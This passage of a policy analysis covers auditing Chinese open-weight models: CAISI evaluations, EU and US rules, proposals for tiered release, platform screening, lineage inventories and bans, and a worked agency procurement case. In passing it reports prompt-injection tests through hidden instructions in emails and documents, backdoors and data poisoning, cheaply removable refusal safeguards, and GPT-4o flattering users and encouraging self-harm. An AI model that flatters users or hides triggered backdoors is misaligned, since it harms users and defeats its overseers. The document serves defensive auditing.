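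New York can fine a developer that meets the thresholds up to $1 million for a first violation, but it would have difficulty collecting from a foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States. The fine would be a stronger deterrent to a developer that also sells its models to American customers.

These gaps affect many of the models people use. OpenRouter is a service that connects customers to models from many developers. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026).

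### Testing Chinese models without their developers

The US government's testing centre CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, can examine an open-weight model without asking anyone. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the model on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science exam to make sure a faulty setup would not cause a poor result.

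CAISI then gave the model nine sets of tasks in areas such as hacking, programming and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. With a 460-point gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

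By this measure, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had matched models only two months old. On the public science exam, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so it probably didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

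CAISI has an interest in the results of its evaluations, though. When NIST, its parent agency, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the Secretary of Commerce presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can repeat the public tests, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on the private ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as capability. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked.

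CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound because it did not test the model with its refusals removed, which is the version a regulator should worry about most.

Without the weights, UK AISI and the US CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from 41 Chrome tasks alone. They published their joint results on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the Chrome tasks and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had earlier reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

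Testing before release is still worthwhile, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). None of the American measures described above would have required this delay.

### Restrictions from Beijing

Foreign auditors can test Chinese models this way only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them. In July 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts expected Chinese regulation to change, perhaps soon, as open models closed the gap with the best closed ones. Later that month, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models.

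Uren thinks the Chinese government will soon stop tolerating a practice that gives the public powerful hacking tools with removable safeguards. But openness has brought Chinese companies users abroad, and the government has promoted AI as a global public good. The plans were still known only from reports, and Moonshot has since published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

Export restrictions would not affect copies people abroad have already downloaded. For new models, foreign auditors could lose every check that requires the weights, including ancestry tests and weight comparisons. They could still send prompts to a hosted version if the developer offered one, but they could not tell whether it was the same model that Chinese customers received.

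### No required test for backdoors or ancestry

None of these laws or agreements expressly requires an open-weight developer to test its model for backdoors or to prove where its weights came from. The EU's adversarial testing could include a search for hidden triggers, but Article 55 doesn't mention one. The developer also carries out the testing itself, so a search would give little assurance if the developer is the suspect.

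Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to have measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models where appropriate. The company that builds the system must meet this requirement, even though it may know nothing about how the model it downloaded was trained. The article does not prescribe a particular test. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

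The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned CAISI, a government office, to assess foreign rivals' AI systems, including for possible backdoors. This assignment places no duty on developers. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 include neither a search for backdoors nor the simpler comparison that CrowdStrike and Hirundo made between code written for different clients. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

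The EU relies on developers to declare which earlier models they built on. The code of practice comes with a documentation form for listing these models and providing evidence of authenticity, such as a hash. Nobody has to check these declarations against the weights, and most open-weight developers are exempt from the documentation. If the declared parent model were public, an auditor could check the declaration with little effort by subtracting the parent's weights from the released model's. But no rule described here requires developers to publish their base models, so an auditor may not have the parent's weights.

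## Proposals for auditing open-weight releases, set against the evidence

Current laws mostly rely on developers to describe their own models, with few outside checks. Proposals to change this range from leaving inspection of the published weights to anyone who chooses to do it, to banning some developers' models altogether. Each proposal assumes that someone can establish certain facts about a model, and the weights provide far better evidence for some of those facts than for others.

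### Leaving scrutiny to anyone who downloads the model

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

Defenders of open weights treat publication as a form of oversight. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders with the weights can look for bugs, biases and gaps between what a developer claims and how the model behaves. Outsiders can also attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has an interest in that conclusion.

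Good evidence supports this view. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 without asking DeepSeek, and volunteers checked claims about Reflection-70B's origin by subtracting one set of weights from another. Published weights also stay available, so auditors could run a better backdoor test invented in 2028 on models from 2026, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model before anyone runs the new test.

This scrutiny begins only after the release can no longer be undone. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. There is also no requirement that anyone examine a published model, and Tse and colleagues concede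 that the benefits depend on outsiders having the skill and coordination to act on what they find.

Publishing a model's weights is not a substitute for an audit. Outsiders can use the weights to test for shared ancestry with a public model or to demonstrate a fault, but not to confirm what the developer left out of the training data. There is still a fair argument for publishing them, because a closed model may have the same faults and fewer people able to find them.

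### Access to data, methods and staff before release

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an earlier paper led by Casper, argues that auditors need more than the ability to prompt a model. With the weights and internal vectors, they can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and fine-tune it. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

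Publishing an open-weight model gives outsiders access to its weights, but not to the developer's code or staff. A pre-release audit would therefore be most useful for checking what is hardest to determine from the weights. An auditor inside Moonshot, for example, could have read the code that filtered K3.1 Pro's training data and asked the staff who wrote it what else differed from the unfiltered version.

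In a 2026 paper on 16 open problems, Casper and colleagues set out a research agenda that leaves governance strategies out of scope. They call for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. They also explain that an open model's history is hard to reconstruct because different people in different countries often modify it over several rounds, any of which could introduce a backdoor. An audit of the original developer would cover only the first round.

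Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or private data. The 2024 paper proposes combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the developer's own machines under a confidentiality agreement. These safeguards address leaks reasonably well but don't help when a developer refuses to be audited. A government has the most leverage before release, when it can still delay the product, and very little over a foreign company that has already uploaded the weights.

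Even with full access and a willing developer, an audit would not reveal every problem. An auditor could read a large dataset for years without noticing a few hundred poisoned pages, and the developer might not know about them either.

### Releasing models in tiers

A third group of proposals would make the degree of openness depend on the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks. It also calls for rules that distinguish between models, because some of the ten most-downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

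Tse and colleagues work this out in more detail. They judge a release by four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model | Publishes the weights, with documentation |
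| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards | Releases in stages, or gives access only to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the example given for the yellow zone. Z.ai first let approved security partners test the model, then offered it through its own service, and finally published the weights. The staging gave defenders a head start but did not make the model's safeguards durable. Anthropic's researchers later bypassed them in most tests, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

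To put a model in the green zone, an auditor has to know the most anyone could get out of it after modifying it. Tse and colleagues recommend simulating such attacks before release. This gives a better lower bound on the danger, rather than the tighter upper bound they describe, because a more skilled attacker may do better than the auditor.

The framework partly allows for this by setting stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, but nobody knows how large the safety margin should be. A second attempt with a higher token limit more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks, so a twofold margin would have been too small.

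The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, on the grounds that they add little to what people can already do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do and not just by how far behind they are. CNAS has the better argument where the danger depends on safeguards. An open model that matches last year's best closed model gives attackers something they did not have before, the same capabilities without monitoring and account bans. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small, acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

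Özcan and colleagues point out that under any voluntary scheme, including their own, one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous, and outsiders cannot verify that a developer followed its safety framework. A delay of several months would still be useful even if only one developer accepted it, because defenders could use the time to fix flaws, but Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks.

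CNAS proposes that the US Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Three days is enough time to run capability tests and warn the likely victims, but not to search seriously for hidden triggers. A reassuring assessment would therefore be weak evidence that the system has no backdoors.

### Screening by hosting platforms

Once a developer publishes the weights, sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope are among the few places where anyone can still check or restrict them. Tse and colleagues expect these platforms and the companies that run the models to take over tasks that a closed developer would do itself, such as verifying customers' identities and monitoring use. They also note that restrictions on how people may use a model often disappear when someone modifies it and uploads it again.

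Platforms can check a model's ancestry by reading relatively little data. If a site received 5,000 new models a day and read 300 megabytes of each, the most that modelDNA needs, it would read 1.5 terabytes a day, slightly less than a single download of Kimi K3. The platform could compare each sample with a set of known base models and ask the uploader to explain any conflict with the declared parent.

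When the site finds a match, it should ask the uploader about it rather than make an accusation, because the match may be wrong. With 37 base models, the site would make 185,000 comparisons a day, so a false match rate of only 0.1% would produce 185 wrong matches a day. The published test of modelDNA was too small to rule out a false match rate of nearly 3%.

Screening for backdoors is much harder, because real backdoors are probably so rare that most flags would be wrong. A platform could use a static test to choose models for a closer look, but a "no backdoor found" badge might mislead people into trusting models that had passed only a weak test.

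If one site rejects a model, the uploader can post it on another or share the file directly. This is a serious problem if the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but less of one if the aim is to inform ordinary users, most of whom download from the large sites and would see a warning there.

A cloud company that runs a model for customers can do more than inspect its weights, since it sees the prompts and outputs and can record the model's internal vectors. It could catch a backdoor trigger when someone used it, which an inspection at upload can't guarantee. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department set security-testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.

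### Lineage records and inventories

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that these models are already widely used and that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

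The committees compare the situation with Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to locate than a radio on a tower, and the committees estimate that replacing a model can take months of work.

One group of recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials among the report's 12 recommendations. A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. For an AI product, it would include the models the product contains and could also list the models those were derived from and their training data.

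An inventory is useful even if nobody suspects sabotage. If researchers find a flaw in a base model, a company with an inventory can look up which of its products are affected. Each user of an open model has to install the fix separately, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. The committees also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a company that doesn't know which models it is running may be breaching a contract.

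The weakness of the inventory is that suppliers fill it in themselves and can leave out anything they want to hide. However, an auditor can use the weights to test a supplier's claim that a particular public model is the parent, or to search a catalogue of likely parents if the supplier names none. Weight evidence therefore supports lineage disclosure better than it supports the other proposals, though a supplier determined to cheat could still try to disguise the model.

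Distillation is harder to audit. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek-R1. An ancestry test would correctly trace one of these models to Qwen or Llama, but an auditor who could not compare it with DeepSeek's own release would have no reason to connect it with DeepSeek. An inventory rule therefore has to specify whether it covers models that supplied only training text, and auditors would have to use records to check for those models.

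Knowing a model's ancestry also doesn't show whether it is safe. A complete chain of respectable names could still include a poisoned dataset.

### Licences and bans

According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the AI developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems. The order, dated July 24, appeared in the Federal Register on October 20. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". National security systems are exempt, and agencies can request exceptions.

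John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wants to go further. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he promotes his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems. According to Smalley, the November report also proposes barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

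The best argument for a ban is that no test can show that a language model has no backdoor, so a buyer with a lot to lose may reasonably refuse a supplier it distrusts without proving that anything is wrong with the model. American suppliers could plant backdoors too, but a US court can order them to hand over their records.

To enforce the ban, though, agencies must recognise the banned models inside other companies' products. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes these third-party uses as a major tracking challenge. Ancestry tests would help if the agency could get the weights, but many suppliers offer only a hosted service. Enforcement therefore depends on the same inventories as the lineage proposals.

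Some of the concern about DeepSeek is also about spying, and that risk depends on how an agency uses the model. A company that runs a chatbot service can read what users type. A weight file on an agency's own server cannot send data out unless the software around it provides a connection. Isolating the server addresses the risk more directly than a rule about the model's ancestry, though it does not prevent biased answers or insecure code.

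*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance asked Congress in December to keep open-weight models available, citing lower costs across many industries. The House committees found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands, and they recommend building one. Until one exists, a broad ban would push some users towards more expensive closed models, which outsiders are less able to inspect.

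A licensing system would go further than these purchasing rules by requiring government permission before anyone published a powerful model. In the United States, it would probably face a constitutional challenge that the government avoids when it only decides what to buy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that it protects weights too. The government could answer that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, while almost nobody reads weights.

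A licensing office would also have to decide what counts as safe enough. If testers showed that a model could break into a bank's computer systems, the office would have good grounds to refuse a licence. But a low test score does not establish the limit of what a model can do, so the office would be partly guessing about the model's abilities whenever it granted a licence.

Finally, a licence or export rule binds only developers within the government's reach. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. American export controls might stop Meta from publishing a model abroad, but they would not stop Moonshot from publishing one in China or an American from downloading it.

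### Which facts each proposal needs

The table matches the proposals to the facts they rely on.

| Property | What weights can show | What more an auditor needs | Proposals that depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File identity | Whether the file matches a published hash | A hash or signature from a trusted source | Inventories, platform screening, bans |
| Ancestry | Shared ancestry with a model whose weights the auditor has | Dates or records to show which came first, and records to show distillation | Inventories, platform screening, bans |
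| Fine-tuning change | Its size and location, and sometimes its subject | The parent's weights, and training records for a full account | Public scrutiny, platform screening |
| Backdoor found | A suspicious change or a possible trigger | A run of the model to confirm it, and records to show intent | Public scrutiny, platform screening |
| Backdoor absent | No general answer, only that a particular test found nothing | A training process that outsiders can check, including the data | Pre-release access |
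| Capability limit | Loose limits on stored facts and on computation per token | Tests with tools and with refusals removed, which still show only a minimum | Tiered release, licensing |
| Data claim | Occasional clues, which may contradict a claim but cannot confirm it | The data, training records and sibling models | Pre-release access |

Tiered release and licensing, which would restrict publication, depend on the fact that is hardest to get: the most a model can do. No test can establish that limit, so regulators would have to choose a safety margin and defend it as a judgement. Inventories depend mainly on identifying the released files and the models they were derived from. Congress could require inventories now and have auditors check a sample against the weights.

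### An agency is offered a model of unknown ancestry

Suppose a contractor offers a US civilian agency a 32-billion-parameter model for summarising benefit claims. The contractor delivers the weights and describes the model as "fine-tuned in America", but doesn't name the base model. The agency would run the model on its own servers and has to comply with the DeepSeek order.

The agency first records the files' hashes, checks that the weights are in the safetensors format, and has a programmer read the chat template and any Python code. If these checks find no problems, it can conclude that the weight files will not run code when opened and that the accompanying programs look harmless. It can also write the hashes into the contract so that any later change to the model triggers a new review.

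The agency next checks the model's ancestry, before any behaviour, because a match could end the purchase. It compares the weights with a catalogue of public models and finds a link to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with a p-value too small to attribute to chance. The contractor's description was incomplete, since an American company had fine-tuned a Chinese base model. The current order does not ban Qwen, but if Moolenaar's bill became law, this result might be enough to rule the model out.

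The agency still has to find out whether DeepSeek was involved. One of DeepSeek's models from January 2025 is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's answers, so the contractor could have started from that version instead of Alibaba's. The agency can adapt the calculation used for merged models. If x₀ is the Qwen base, x₁ is DeepSeek's version and y is the contractor's model, then

y − x₀ ≈ β(x₁ − x₀)

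A β near 1 means that the contractor's model contains nearly all of DeepSeek's change, and the agency should reject it or request an exception. A β near 0 suggests that the contractor did not start from DeepSeek's version. The contractor could still have trained Qwen on DeepSeek's answers, which the weights would not show. To check for that, the agency needs a signed statement about the source of the training data and the right to inspect the data.

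If the model had matched nothing in the catalogue, the agency could not have concluded that the contractor built it from scratch, because the parent model might have been missing from the catalogue or someone might have disguised the contractor's model. The reasonable response would be to ask the contractor to name the parent, test the answer, and turn down the deal if the contractor refused.

Once the agency knows the parent model, it subtracts the parent's weights from the released model's and reads the words associated with the strongest directions in the difference. Words about benefits, income and disability would fit the contractor's account. A prominent group of words about a particular nationality, for example, would be a reason to test how the model treats claimants of that nationality. If only expected words appear, the agency has learned what the main change was about, but the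 model could still contain a small hidden change.

The agency then runs the model. It uses a trigger scanner and tests the model with and without any suspected trigger the scanner finds. It also submits pairs of claims that differ only in the applicant's name, birthplace or employer, and has staff check the summaries. If they find no serious errors in 3,000 randomly chosen claims, the true rate of serious errors on similar claims could still be as high as 0.1%, or 200 a year for an office that handles 200,000 claims. The test also provides almost no evidence about claims containing a trigger that nobody thought to try.

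At this point the agency knows that the file is intact, that the model descends from Qwen, roughly what the fine-tuning was about, and how well the model does on ordinary claims. It must trust that Alibaba's base model has no backdoor, and that the contractor didn't add a rare one and told the truth about its training data. More tests of the weights would reduce these doubts only slightly.

The agency can limit the damage from misplaced trust in the model by keeping the server off the internet, giving the model no power to approve or reject a claim, and having staff compare a random sample of summaries with the original files every week. Those precautions make the model a reasonable purchase for summarising documents. They would not be enough for a model that wrote software for the agency's payment system, because a flaw in that code could remain after the agency switched the model off.
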